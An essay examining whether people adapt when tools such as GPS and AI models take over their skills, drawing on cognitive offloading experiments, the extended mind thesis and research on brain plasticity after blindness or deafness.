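# Do people adapt when technology takes over their skills? The arguments from brain plasticity and GPS navigation

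## The claim that people adapt, and the four premises it needs

When a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it get less practice, and many become worse at it. Critics have complained that writing weakens memory, that calculators weaken mental arithmetic, and that satellite navigation weakens the sense of direction. Since ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, they have made the same complaint about AI models, which can draft, summarise and reason for people. Few people deny that some skill is lost, but there is disagreement about whether the loss matters.

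One answer is that people adapt. The machine frees time and mental effort, and people put these to uses at least as good as the old one. People usually support this answer with two comparisons. When someone loses a sense, the brain compensates, and areas that would have served that sense respond to the others. And when GPS became common in cars and phones, drivers stopped reading maps and seem no worse off. The opposite answer is that skill and judgement decline with disuse, that people lose some of the meaning they find in doing things themselves, and that they may not put the freed effort to good use.

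The example throughout is a driver who learned her city from a paper map and several years of wrong turns. She now follows directions from a phone on her dashboard.

### Offloading and the loss of skill

Psychologists call what she did cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a note, a map or an AI model, to reduce the mental work of a task. Offloading rarely removes all the work. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* says the tool changes how person and device divide the operations. The driver still has to watch for the turning and notice if she has typed in the wrong Church Street.

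Her paper map was a form of offloading too. In *How Generative AI Can Rot Your Brain*, Wexler recalls lightly dismissing a college-age son's remark that GPS was a crutch by replying that a map is one too. Wexler now agrees with the son, because a map reader has to work out the route and a GPS user does not. Tools therefore differ in how much of a task they take over, and AI can take over a great deal. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* contrasts search engines, which take over memory, and calculators, which take over computation, with generative AI, which can take over reasoning and evaluation.

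Suppose that after five years the driver can no longer plan a trip across town by herself. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill by a person or workforce because a machine now does the task. In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport draws on the Marxist political economist Harry Braverman, who argued in 1974 that companies were using new technology to strip workers of skill. Newport concludes that workers who hand skilled activity to machines become easier to control. The driver at least chose to use her phone, whereas an employee may have no say in which tasks a machine takes over.

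Her daughter learned to drive with the phone already on the dashboard, so she never had the skill. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task during the learning years. It is easily confused with deskilling. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss of skills through outsourcing tasks to AI, yet one of its examples is a person who relies on a language model to write a first academic essay, and who therefore has no essay-writing skill to lose.

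Mother and daughter will both reach their destination while the phone works. The difference the phone has made shows only in their unaided performance, meaning how well each does the task without the tool. Shaastra's *Your brain outsourced* (2026) raises the possibility that the harm from AI may also stay hidden until people have to think without it, and compares this to drivers losing GPS overnight.

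### Plato, Whitehead and their successors

The worry that people lose skills they hand over to technology goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*. In the English translation at the Perseus Digital Library, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who invents letters and offers them to King Thamus as "an elixir of memory and wisdom". Thamus replies that people who trust writing will stop exercising their memories and grow forgetful, so Theuth has found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". He adds that pupils will read much without instruction and will seem to know many things of which they are ignorant. The Baffler applies the passage to the AI boom, to challenge technology companies' promise to free people's attention for better things.

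Thamus may have been right that writing would weaken memory but wrong about whether the gains would outweigh the loss. Public Policy Forum's *Brain Health in the Age of AI* (2026) takes roughly the view that writing reduced the need for enormous memories and freed mental resources for more complex problems. People can lose a skill and still do better, but showing that they do takes further argument, because the loss alone doesn't settle whether they are better or worse off.

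The classic statement on the other side is in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), by the philosopher and mathematician Whitehead. Whitehead attacked the copybook advice that people should always think about what they are doing, and argued that civilisation advances as people enlarge "the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". Whitehead saw acts of thought as scarce, like cavalry charges, which a commander can order only a few times, with fresh horses, and should save for the decisive moment. The main example was algebra. The rule that the order of addition makes no difference takes a long, clumsy sentence to state in words, but readers can take in the symbols almost mechanically, which frees their minds for harder problems.

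*A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024) reads the sentence about civilisation as a forecast of automation, and defenders of AI can use it that way, though it fits less well than it seems to. A mathematician who manipulates symbols without thinking has learned the notation and still carries out the step. Similarly, a driver who knows the way by heart still does the navigating, whereas one who follows a phone has handed it over and does not keep it as a habit. Whitehead's argument strongly supports the idea that attention is scarce and worth saving, but it has little bearing on what happens to a skill that nobody exercises.

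David Eagleman, a Stanford neuroscientist and popular writer on the brain, gives a present-day version of the claim that is harder to dismiss because it concedes more. In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he separates "vicious friction", such as copying figures between spreadsheets, from "virtuous friction", such as working out how a business ought to run. He thinks people should give AI the first kind of work and keep the second for themselves, with AI as a partner. He says schools went through this with calculators, and children can now spend a couple of days on long division where they might have spent six months. He also says he became about three times as capable at home repairs in half a year by asking ChatGPT about unfamiliar parts and remembering the answers. Someone who just pastes an AI's answer into an email presumably gains little.

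This version of the argument starts from the concession that people lose skills. It rests on four premises: attention and time are limited, people can choose to give up the dullest tasks, what they do instead is more demanding, and the tool will remain available. Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* takes the argument furthest. It draws on Aristotle to argue that if AI does the lower-order mental work, people can turn to contemplation, the activity he ranked highest and thought most people could not sustain.

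Blashki (2025), who teaches at the University of Melbourne, takes the opposing side in *As AI gets smarter, are we getting dumber?*, arguing that people gain understanding and confidence through struggle, so a tool that removes the struggle also removes the learning and some of the motivation. Similarly, taking a helicopter to a summit gives the same view as climbing but builds none of the strength. Blashki agrees that brains "adapt" when people outsource a mental task, but says they do so by "shifting resources elsewhere – or just going idle". Much of the disagreement is about whether those resources do go idle.

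### The brain and the dashboard

The comparison with the brain rests on neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to change its connections and responses with experience, practice or injury. Eagleman traces the word to William James, who observed that a plastic material takes a new shape and then holds it. The brain changes in this way all the time, even when someone learns a stranger's name.

The more striking claim is that the brain puts unused areas to other work. In Mindscape's *David Eagleman on Tapping Into the Livewired Brain*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Eagleman gives the main lesson as "no real estate ever sits unused, no land lies fallow". In a child blind from birth, the area that would have become visual cortex takes on hearing, touch and other work. Something similar happens to the auditory cortex in a deaf child. After someone loses an arm, the brain's map of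 the body changes to match. Eagleman adds that blind people hear and feel better than sighted people because they devote more of the brain to those senses. Neuroscientists disagree about how far an area takes on a new job, but this is the popular picture, and it is easy to extend to technology: if the brain reuses the visual cortex of blind people, surely it will also reuse whatever the driver used to plan her routes.

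Eagleman himself told The Diary Of A CEO that people who retire, watch television and see fewer friends are at risk of decline because they stop meeting challenges. He recommends that people take up something new as soon as they get good at the old thing. This advice would be unnecessary if people automatically put freed capacity to good use.

The Humanist's *GPS Stole Our Sense of Direction* uses brain plasticity to argue the opposite. It compares the brain to a collection of muscles that grow with exercise and wither with neglect. Another farmer can plant an abandoned field, but no other muscle gains the strength that a wasted one loses. The fact that brains change is consistent with both comparisons, so it cannot on its own show which is right.

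GPS is a common comparison. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises an essay by Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Greg Beato, who call large language models a kind of "informational GPS". They argue that navigation systems increase people's agency "at literally every turn" by showing them where they are and what is around them, and that AI will do the same for people working through a legal document or an unfamiliar science. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* is more worried about AI but accepts that, if directions are always available and seldom wrong, a traveller arrives just the same whether the directions come from a phone or from the hippocampus, a brain structure needed for remembering events and learning the layout of places.

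People who worry about losing skills cite GPS at least as often. Blashki and The Humanist both use it as an example of decline that has already happened, pointing to research on spatial memory. An article carried by the National Education Policy Center describes Inuit hunters who still had to know the land after they adopted rifles and snowmobiles. Ethnographers wrote that with GPS, a navigator could "travel successfully knowing nothing about navigation and very little about the environment".

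Both sides can use the same example because Hoffman and Beato describe the driver with her phone on, while Blashki is interested in how she navigates with it off. She could easily be better at navigating with the phone than before, and worse without it.

### The four premises

The argument that a driver who has lost her skill at finding the way is no worse off, because people adapt, depends on four premises.

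The first premise, *release*, is that offloading a skill frees a resource. The resource might be time, attention or, in the brain version of the argument, neural tissue. Whitehead's comparison of thought to cavalry depends on this premise. The premise fails if following and checking the phone takes as much attention as planning the route did. It also fails, at least for neural tissue, if the brain is like a muscle, since resting one muscle frees nothing for other muscles to use.

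The next premise is *redeployment*, that the freed resource goes to other uses. The driver might talk to her passenger or think about a problem from work. She might also do nothing in particular, which Blashki calls "going idle". Writers often assert release and redeployment together, as Public Policy Forum does about writing, but freed attention may go unused.

*Worth* is the premise that those other uses are at least as valuable as what the person gave up. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a researcher who used to spend hours hunting for sources and can now spend that time thinking about what they mean. This seems a clear gain unless the hunt was part of how the researcher came to understand the field. The driver, too, may have given up more than route-planning, such as a feel for how the districts of her city fit together. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* starts from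 the intuition that some of these losses matter and others do not. It finds nothing wrong with using a robot vacuum cleaner but something wrong with asking a language model whom to date, and it draws on the philosophy of education to explain the difference.

The last premise, *no later need*, is that the person will not miss the lost skill. This requires Transformer's two conditions, that directions are always available and rarely mistaken. If the battery dies, the driver knows at once that she has no directions, but she may need some of her old knowledge of the city to notice a wrong one. Policy Options gives the more serious example of a nursing assistant in an emergency room who guesses at the dose of a heart medicine.

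Neither analogy supports all four premises. The brain analogy is meant to establish release and redeployment, and blind people's keener hearing lends a little support to worth. It does not support the premise of no later need, since a blind person would still have plenty of use for sight, and nobody concludes from the reuse of visual cortex that going blind is harmless. The GPS analogy is meant to establish worth and no later need, on the grounds that drivers stopped reading maps and life went on at least as well. It does not show whether this freed any of their attention or, if so, where that attention went. The full argument takes two premises from each analogy, and it is fair to ask whether premises drawn from such different cases all hold in a third, the use of AI.

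A defender of GPS could drop the argument about redeployment and say only that the phone gets the driver there sooner. That may be a good reason to use GPS, but it does not depend on people adapting. Similarly, if one premise fails for some skill, the tool may still be worth having on balance, but its users cannot count on adaptation to make up for the loss.

### Three things "adapt" can mean

The verb "adapt" also causes confusion. A brain adapts when its connections and responses change. Nobody has to decide on this change, and it may be unwelcome. For example, a brain that has stopped storing street layouts because its owner navigates by phone has adapted to the phone.

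A person adapts by choosing new activities, as the driver does when she starts listening to Portuguese podcasts on her commute. Whether people do this depends on their curiosity, money and free time, and on whether an employer chooses the new activities for them.

An economy adapts by creating new work and new institutions, often over generations. Wladawsky-Berger cites a 2019 estimate by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that GPS had generated roughly $1.4 trillion across a range of industries by 2017. An article in Fast Company Middle East draws on the researcher Carlota Perez, who holds that each technological revolution has a turbulent installation phase, when old institutions start to fail, and then a deployment phase, when society rebuilds them to suit the technology. The article credits peer review and the seminar with turning an earlier collapse of skills into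 the scientific revolution, but adds that such adaptation requires somebody to design the new institutions first.

Evidence for one of these premises is not evidence for the others. GPS could create a trillion dollars of new business even if every driver's sense of direction got worse. Brain plasticity does not guarantee new work for a 55-year-old taxi driver when people no longer pay for knowledge of the streets. Redeployment can happen across an economy without reaching most of the people whose skills went out of use, if the new work goes to their grandchildren.

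## What handing a mental task to a tool frees, and what it costs

Psychologists can test whether handing a mental task to a tool frees people to do better at other tasks. They give people something to remember, let some of them save it on a computer, and compare how well everyone does on the next task. Those who saved it sometimes do better, but the gain depends on conditions that Whitehead's cavalry comparison leaves out, and people tend to forget what they save.

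### Why people offload

Risko and Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) counts even tilting one's head to look at a rotated image as offloading. People offload partly because working memory, which holds the information they are using, has little room. *Offloading items from memory* describes an experiment by Risko and Dunn in which the people who remembered the fewest letters without help were the most likely to offload when they had the choice. People also dislike mental effort. In a column for SIOP, a professional body for workplace psychologists, Shaloma Logan cites research by Kool and colleagues (2010) showing that people choose an easier option when they can find one.

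Neither reason would be very worrying if people were good judges of when they need help. In Risko and Gilbert's model, as *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* explains it, people choose between memory and a tool according to what they believe about each, and these beliefs can be wrong. Gilbert tested this by adjusting the difficulty of a visual judgement task so that everyone scored about the same, then asking people how confident they were, so differences in confidence did not reflect ability. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* reports that the less confident people still set more reminders in a separate memory task, but that the evidence on how far confidence carries over between tasks is mixed. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) adds that people tend to offload more than they need to, and more still if an experimenter has previously let them offload.

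Beliefs may matter more than incentives in how much people rely on a tool. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found that people practising fractions asked an AI model for fewer complete answers after feedback on how much they were relying on it, whereas a reward for using less help made no detectable difference.

A tool can only free effort that someone would otherwise have spent. If a driver uses her phone to navigate a trip she could easily make from memory, out of self-doubt or habit, she loses some practice and saves very little effort.

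### What saving a file frees

The best evidence that handing a task to a tool frees mental capacity comes from Stone and Storm's *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, the manuscript of a paper that *Psychological Science* published in 2015 as *Saving-Enhanced Memory*. Twenty students each studied a list of ten nouns in a PDF file for 20 seconds. They then either saved the file, believing they could study it again before being tested on it, or closed it without saving. Next they studied a second list, counted backwards in threes for 20 seconds, and recalled as many words from the second list as they could. Each student did this six times, saving the first list on three of them.

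Students recalled 43% of the second list when they had saved the first and 33% when they had not. Stone and Storm then ran two more experiments. In one, with 48 students, half found that they could not open their saved files because the experimenters had locked the folder. In the other, with 40 students, the first list had either eight words or two.

| Experiment and condition | Recall of second list, first list saved | Recall of second list, first list not saved |
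|---|---|---|
| 1: ten-word first list | 43% | 33% |
| 2: saved files open | 39% | 30% |
| 2: saved files never open | 35% | 35% |
| 3: eight-word first list | 44% | 30% |
| 3: two-word first list | 48% | 49% |

The benefit vanished when saving didn't work, and also when the first list was short. Students with only two words to keep in mind recalled nearly half of the second list whether they saved or not. Those with eight words recalled 30% of the second list without saving and 44% with it. Saving therefore restored perhaps three quarters of the recall lost to the longer first list, though this fraction is approximate because it compares different students.

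It is less clear what saving freed for the students. The release premise requires it to free a general resource, such as attention, that people can use for anything. That is the natural reading, but saving may instead reduce interference between lists, which is how *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes Storm and Stone's result. Memory researchers have long known that people told to forget one list remember the next one better, and one explanation is that the old words no longer get mixed up with the new ones. If that is all that happens, saving a word list helps people learn another word list but might do nothing for, say, a conversation.

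Some later work supports it. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) describes a study by Runge and colleagues in which people who had saved a word list did better at mental arithmetic, which has no words to confuse with those on the list. It also reports that Geissler and colleagues found a similar gain on the first five arithmetic problems but not over the full fifteen, so the benefit may be brief. *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset of items is saved* (Fellers and Storm, 2024) extends the original finding to partly saved lists.

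Fabrizio and colleagues' own results are much less encouraging. They ran seven experiments with 892 students, most of whom either took screenshots of some pictures on their phones and only looked at others, or did just one of the two. In one experiment, students who had taken screenshots of a first set of artworks later recognised 56% of them, against 74% for students who had only looked. On a second set, which everyone only looked at, the screenshot group did no better, scoring 69% against 71%. Students who took screenshots did no better at arithmetic afterwards either. The only sign of a benefit was a small improvement in recalling a second set of drawings, and it appeared only under lenient scoring.

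These findings are compatible with Stone and Storm's. In most of the screenshot experiments, nobody had asked the students to remember the pictures, so they were probably not making an effort that a screenshot could save them. Stone and Storm's students were struggling to remember a list and had good reason to stop trying. Offloading seems to free mental capacity when people are working to remember something, know that they are, and trust the tool enough to stop. Much everyday offloading is more like the screenshot experiments.

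### What people forget

In the best-known study of what people lose by relying on a tool, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported in *Science* in 2011 that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. When people typed facts into a computer, they later recalled fewer of those they believed it had saved than of those they believed it had erased. But they were better at remembering where to find the saved facts. Wegner had earlier described how people in groups divide up the work of remembering, so that each person needs to know only who knows what. On this view, the computer serves as another member of the group, and remembering where to find a fact is a sensible substitute for remembering the fact itself.

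Sparrow's study has a poor reputation for replication, which it only partly deserves, because the experiment that failed to replicate was not about memory. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 published experiments, including one of Sparrow's that tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of the internet. It measured how long people took to name the colour of words such as "Google". Camerer and colleagues found no such effect. Sparrow objected to details of their design, so Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, tried again with most of those details changed. Hesselmann's data, from 89 people, were five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

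*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) therefore cites Sparrow's study as part of the field's history, not as evidence. That seems too harsh on the study's memory result, which these replications didn't test. Psychologists have since reproduced the difference in memory between saved and deleted facts, although only among people whose practice round had shown them that saving worked. The idea that people compensate by remembering where things are has weaker support. When Fabrizio and colleagues tested it with screenshots, students were worse at remembering the source of pictures they had captured, and did barely better than chance.

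Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured both the benefit and the drawback of offloading in the same people. Participants copied a model pattern on a tablet by dragging pictures of everyday objects into a grid. They couldn't see the model and their copy at the same time, so they had to choose between memorising several pictures at once and repeatedly going back to look at the model. Going back counted as offloading because it left the information on the screen. To discourage it, the experimenters made half the participants wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the model.

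In the first experiment, 172 students copied patterns of twelve pictures. Those who could look at the original without waiting did so more often and finished each pattern in about 49 seconds, compared with 55 for the others, not counting the enforced waits. They were no more accurate, because almost everyone copied the patterns correctly. In a surprise test afterwards, everyone had to rebuild the patterns from memory. The students who had offloaded more put 5.9 of the twelve pictures in the right place, while the others placed 7.1 correctly.

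The test was a surprise, and people have no reason to learn what they don't expect to need. So in a second experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues warned half of a new group about the test. The warned students looked at the model less and remembered more, but those who could look freely still did worse than those who had to wait, placing 5.2 of the eight pictures correctly compared with 6.3.

The third experiment came closer to removing the effect on memory. Some students could now copy only one picture per look, which forced them to offload as much as possible. Without a warning, they later placed 1.8 pictures out of twelve. With a warning, they placed 4.2, which was not reliably fewer than students who had chosen how often to look, although they were still somewhat worse at recognising which pictures they had seen. The warned students also spent about 45 seconds on each pattern, compared with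 35 for the unwarned students. They seem to have used the time that offloading had saved to remember more.

After their second experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues suspected that the capacity people free by offloading is mostly "lost", meaning that it doesn't go into learning. Their third experiment showed that people can use it, at least when they have a great deal of it and a definite goal. Stone and Storm's students also had a use for theirs, because they had a second list to learn. Nobody gives the driver a second task. If she has nothing in mind to do with the attention her phone frees, these experiments give little reason to expect that she will use it, and Blashki's phrase "going idle" may describe the result fairly well.

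### From a list of words to a skill

Each of these experiments lasted a single session. Stone and Storm's students recalled the second list 20 seconds after studying it, and Grinschgl and colleagues' first experiment took about an hour. The experiments also concern stored items, such as words and pictures, which are very different from skills.

Trying to remember a list takes up working memory, so it makes sense that saving the list frees some. A skill takes up none when it is not in use. While the driver sits at her desk, her ability to plan a route across town takes up none of her attention, so losing that ability cannot free any. The phone spares her the effort of planning routes she would otherwise have planned herself. Over five years that may add up to a lot of effort, but she could have had the same relief and kept the skill by practising it now and then, because the relief comes from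 using the phone and the loss of skill is only a side effect.

Stone and Storm's results are evidence that handing a task to a tool reduces mental load, but not that forgetting how to do the task increases mental capacity. A lasting increase would have to come from something else, perhaps changes in the brain itself.

The alarming conclusions go beyond the evidence too. If a student can't rebuild a pattern of kitchenware that he copied from a tablet, that doesn't show that he has become more forgetful in general. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) cites a review by Richmond and Taylor, which holds that findings about external storage should not be generalized beyond the tasks that produced them. It also cites Cash and colleagues, who warn against inferring a broad decline in basic abilities from AI use. Risko told Technology Networks in 2016 that there was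 not yet much research on the long-term effects of offloading.

### The extended mind

Some philosophers would question whether the driver has lost anything. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. As Margondai and colleagues summarise the argument, the notebook counts as part of Otto's thinking if it is reliably available, it is easy to consult, and he believes what it contains without checking. If the driver's phone meets the same conditions, it is part of her thinking too, so she still knows the way across town, and testing her without the phone would mean testing her with part of her memory removed.

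The extended mind thesis is a bolder claim than the argument that people adapt, which concedes that a skill is lost. Someone who accepts the thesis can say that the skill has only moved to her phone, so there is no loss to compensate for, and it doesn't matter whether she frees any attention or what she does with it. But the skill then depends entirely on the phone.

A tool that hardly ever fails is better to have than one that fails every week, but it is in one respect worse to lose, because its users have no reason to prepare for the loss. The students in Stone and Storm's experiment met the locked folder every time, so they could learn not to rely on saving. They lost the benefit of saving but were otherwise no worse off. A driver whose phone fails once in five years has no reason to remember the streets until the day she needs them, and she can't learn them that afternoon.

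Stored information can also change without its user noticing. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), 72 students typed lists of about twenty spoken words into a computer file, counted backwards for 30 seconds, and then wrote out each list with the file in front of them. While the students were counting after the fourth list, the researchers secretly added a word to the file. Every student copied it out. When the added word was in the middle of the list, students were on average 79% confident that they had heard it, compared with 89% for the words they had actually heard. When it was at the top, their average confidence fell to 46%. Across three such experiments, people rarely noticed the change, and many later remembered the added word as genuine.

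Clark and Chalmers answer that ordinary memory is also full of errors, and that other people can plant false memories by suggestion, yet nobody concludes that memory lies outside the mind. This seems right as an argument about what belongs to the mind, but it doesn't help the students much. They had typed the real words less than a minute earlier, but because they trusted the file, they had little in memory to check it against.

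Clark, Smart and Clowes argued in 2025 that AI models which look up information in outside stores are structured much like an extended mind. Margondai and colleagues reply that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, whereas a sensible person should check an AI model, because models can be confidently wrong. Someone who uses a model well is therefore consulting it, as they might a colleague, and the model fails the test for being part of the mind. If they believe it without checking, it passes the test, but they take on its mistakes. As models improve, believing them without checking becomes more reasonable, and people have less reason to keep the knowledge they would need to catch the remaining errors.

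Otto also wrote his notebook himself, and he owns it. Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), for tools that people think with but shouldn't automatically believe. The risks they list include dependency, the decline of the user's own ability, and manipulation through the tool. The driver's map belongs to a company that can change it overnight and could, without her noticing, start sending her past shops that paid for the traffic.

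## What the brain does after the loss of sight, hearing or a limb

The best evidence that the brain can make lasting use of areas left idle by a loss comes from people and animals that have lost sight, hearing or a limb, which are much greater losses than that of a skill. In someone born blind, a large part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, never receives signals from working eyes. According to the popular account that Eagleman gives, hearing and touch take over this part. Neuroscientists agree that the visual areas of blind people respond to touch and sound, but they disagree about whether these areas have taken on a new function and whether they explain why many blind people hear and feel so well.

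### Braille and the visual cortex

Braille characters are patterns of up to six raised dots, which people read with a fingertip. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues used a scanner that measures blood flow to study people who had been blind since early life. When they read Braille, their primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes normally first reach the cortex, became active. It also became active when they did other tasks that required telling things apart by touch, whereas sighted people's visual cortex was not involved in such tasks, as Sadato explains in *How the Blind "See" Braille* (2005). *Neural networks for Braille reading by the blind* describes the same activity in eight skilled readers, whichever index finger they used. Neuroscientists call it cross-modal plasticity when brain areas that normally serve one sense respond to another.

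An area can be active without doing anything useful, so in 1997 Cohen and colleagues tested whether the visual cortex helps blind people read Braille. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which magnetic pulses from a coil over the scalp briefly disrupt the cortex underneath. According to Makin and Krakauer's *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), blind readers made twice as many errors when the pulses were aimed at their visual cortex as when they were fired into the air. Sadato adds that the pulses did not disturb sighted people's sense of touch.

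Merabet, Hamilton and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, cite the case of a skilled Braille reader, blind from birth, who suddenly could not read Braille after damage to the visual cortex on both sides. *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2007) reports that stimulating the visual cortex made sighted people see flashes of light, but made some blind Braille readers feel something in their fingers.

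The age at which the loss occurs makes a large difference. Cohen's team found no disruption of touch in people who had gone blind later in life. Sadato's team found that primary visual cortex responded to touch only in people who had lost their sight before age 16. The visual association areas, which handle later stages of visual processing, responded in people who had gone blind at any age, including some who had never learned Braille.

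This makes it harder to attribute blind people's fine sense of touch to primary visual cortex. Sadato describes a study by Goldreich and Kanics in which blind people could feel finer gratings than sighted people, regardless of how much they had seen as children or how well they read Braille. If the advantage doesn't depend on early blindness, it presumably doesn't depend on an area that responds to touch only in people who went blind early. Sadato suggests that the association areas may provide the finer touch, and that primary visual cortex gives people who went blind early a further advantage at recognising shapes.

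### Five days in a blindfold

Merabet and colleagues wanted to know how quickly these responses could begin. They gave 47 sighted adults five days of Braille lessons, for four to six hours a day, plus two hours of games such as dominoes played by touch. Some, chosen at random, wore a light-proof blindfold from Monday morning until Friday afternoon, while the others wore one only for training and tests. Most of the first group began to have vivid hallucinations of people and objects after a day or two.

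By Friday, the people who had worn blindfolds all week misidentified about 24% of Braille characters, compared with about 30% for those who hadn't, although only 15 people had complete results on this test. Both groups improved equally on simpler tests of touch. The blindfolded group's visual cortex now responded more to touch than the other group's did. In a separate set of 15 people, magnetic stimulation over the visual cortex raised the blindfolded learners' errors from 21% to 29% and had no reliable effect on the others.

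A day after the blindfolds came off, the extra response was gone and stimulation no longer caused errors. But the learners still read Braille about as well as they had the day before. They seem to have kept the skill after the visual cortex stopped contributing to it, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest decline.

Merabet and colleagues argue that new nerve fibres can't grow across the brain in five days, so the connections that carry touch to the visual cortex must already exist in sighted people, and vision normally masks them. They think these connections may strengthen and new ones may form if blindness continues.

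### Which abilities improve

Experiments on deaf cats are more precise, because researchers can switch off a small part of an animal's cortex by cooling it with a surgically implanted tube (VCU News, 2010), then let it recover. Lomber, Meredith and Kral, in *Cross-modal plasticity in specific auditory cortices underlies visual compensations in the deaf*, used this method on cats born deaf. Makin and Krakauer report that the study compared only three deaf cats with three hearing cats. On a long series of visual tests, the deaf cats did better only at locating things at the far edge of their vision and at detecting motion.

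Lomber and colleagues then cooled an area of auditory cortex that hearing cats use to locate sounds. The deaf cats lost their advantage at locating things by sight and did about as well as the hearing cats, whose vision did not worsen. Cooling another area involved in locating sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage at detecting motion. These areas seem to have been doing roughly their usual work, using information from the eyes instead of the ears. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Lomber concludes that the cortex is organised more by task than by sense. He also cites a review that found that deaf people also improve at specific visual tasks rather than at seeing in general.

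Makin and Krakauer also describe a 2011 experiment on cats that had gone deaf eight days after birth. These cats were no better than hearing cats at locating things by sight. But when the researchers cooled a sound-locating area on one side of the brain, the deaf cats almost entirely lost the ability to locate things on the opposite side. They had come to depend on auditory cortex for a visual task without getting better at it. When the researchers cooled part of the visual cortex instead, both deaf and hearing cats failed the task, so auditory cortex could assist visual cortex but not replace it.

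Blind people's hearing also improves in only some respects. *Human click-based echolocation* (Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues, 2021) lists studies in which blind people were better than sighted people at locating sounds off to the side, locating sounds with one ear and judging how far away a sound was. But people blind from an early age can be worse at judging how high up a sound comes from, or where three successive sounds are in relation to one another. Vision may normally help people learn these judgements.

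Some blind people use echolocation, clicking with their mouths and listening for echoes from nearby objects. Thaler, De Vos and colleagues tested eight blind people who had echolocated daily for more than three years (*Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, 2019). They could detect when an object half a metre away had moved by three centimetres.

Norman and colleagues' training study suggests that this owes more to practice than to spare visual cortex. They taught echolocation to 12 blind and 14 sighted people in 20 sessions over ten weeks. The trainees judged the size of discs and the angle of a board, found their way through simulated mazes, and used clicks to get around real buildings and streets. Both groups improved considerably, and on some tasks they did about as well as blind experts. The blind trainees learned no faster than the sighted ones, who scored higher on some tasks,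 probably because they were younger, with a median age of 26 compared with 45.

Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024), in *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, scanned the same people before and after the course. Across the blind and sighted groups combined, primary visual cortex responded more to echoes after training. The sighted trainees were still using that cortex to see, so it can respond to another sense without first falling out of use.

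### Ferrets with visual input to auditory cortex

The experiments that come closest to giving a brain area a new function began with surgery on newborn ferrets. Normally, signals from a ferret's eyes reach visual cortex through a relay deep in the brain, and signals from its ears reach auditory cortex through a separate relay. On the first day after birth, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the auditory relay, so auditory cortex developed while receiving signals from the eye. In the adult ferrets, patches of auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does.

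In 2000 von Melchner and colleagues tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. They trained ferrets rewired on one side of the brain to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. Then they destroyed the normal visual relay on that side, so the ferrets depended mainly on the rewired route. The ferrets could still tell lights from sounds. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting lights on the affected side but still responded to sounds. The auditory cortex had therefore made a form of vision possible.

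Makin and Krakauer call this a powerful demonstration, but deny that auditory cortex had acquired a new function. The ferrets only had to detect a light, which requires much the same processing as detecting a sound. Nobody had shown that the ferrets used the new responses to angled lines to see angles. Primary auditory and visual cortex also have similar basic wiring. Von Melchner and colleagues themselves suggested that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". The result might have been different if the signals had gone to an area with different wiring, such as prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The new input also reached auditory cortex only because surgeons had redirected it.

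New input can also interfere with what a brain area already does. Mao and Pallas found that visual signals invaded auditory cortex and made hearing worse (Georgia State University, 2012). They hoped to find ways to limit this kind of plasticity after brain injury, so that patients could keep the area's original function.

### The case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer accept that experience changes the brain, but they dispute cortical reorganisation, the idea that a brain area can take on a new function, beyond strengthening abilities it already had. In their view, an area has reorganised only if it receives an input it doesn't normally get, it performs a computation it doesn't normally perform, and the rest of the brain can use the result to guide behaviour. They argue that none of the classic studies convincingly shows all three.

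They explain the Braille results by arguing that the visual areas of sighted people already respond weakly to touch and sound. When sighted people learn Braille, they activate a "visual" area that deals with written words, as blind readers do. In blind people, the feel of hands activates an area that responds to the sight of hands and bodies in sighted people. On this view, blindness removes a strong visual signal that masked weaker ones from touch and sound. Practice then makes the weaker signals more useful, but the area keeps doing the same kind of work.

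They also have doubts about the stimulation experiments. Pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the part of the touch cortex that serves the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex was only helping with touch. Later work suggested that such pulses interfere with understanding words, so the errors may have had little to do with feeling the dots. The effects of repeated pulses also spread to other parts of the brain.

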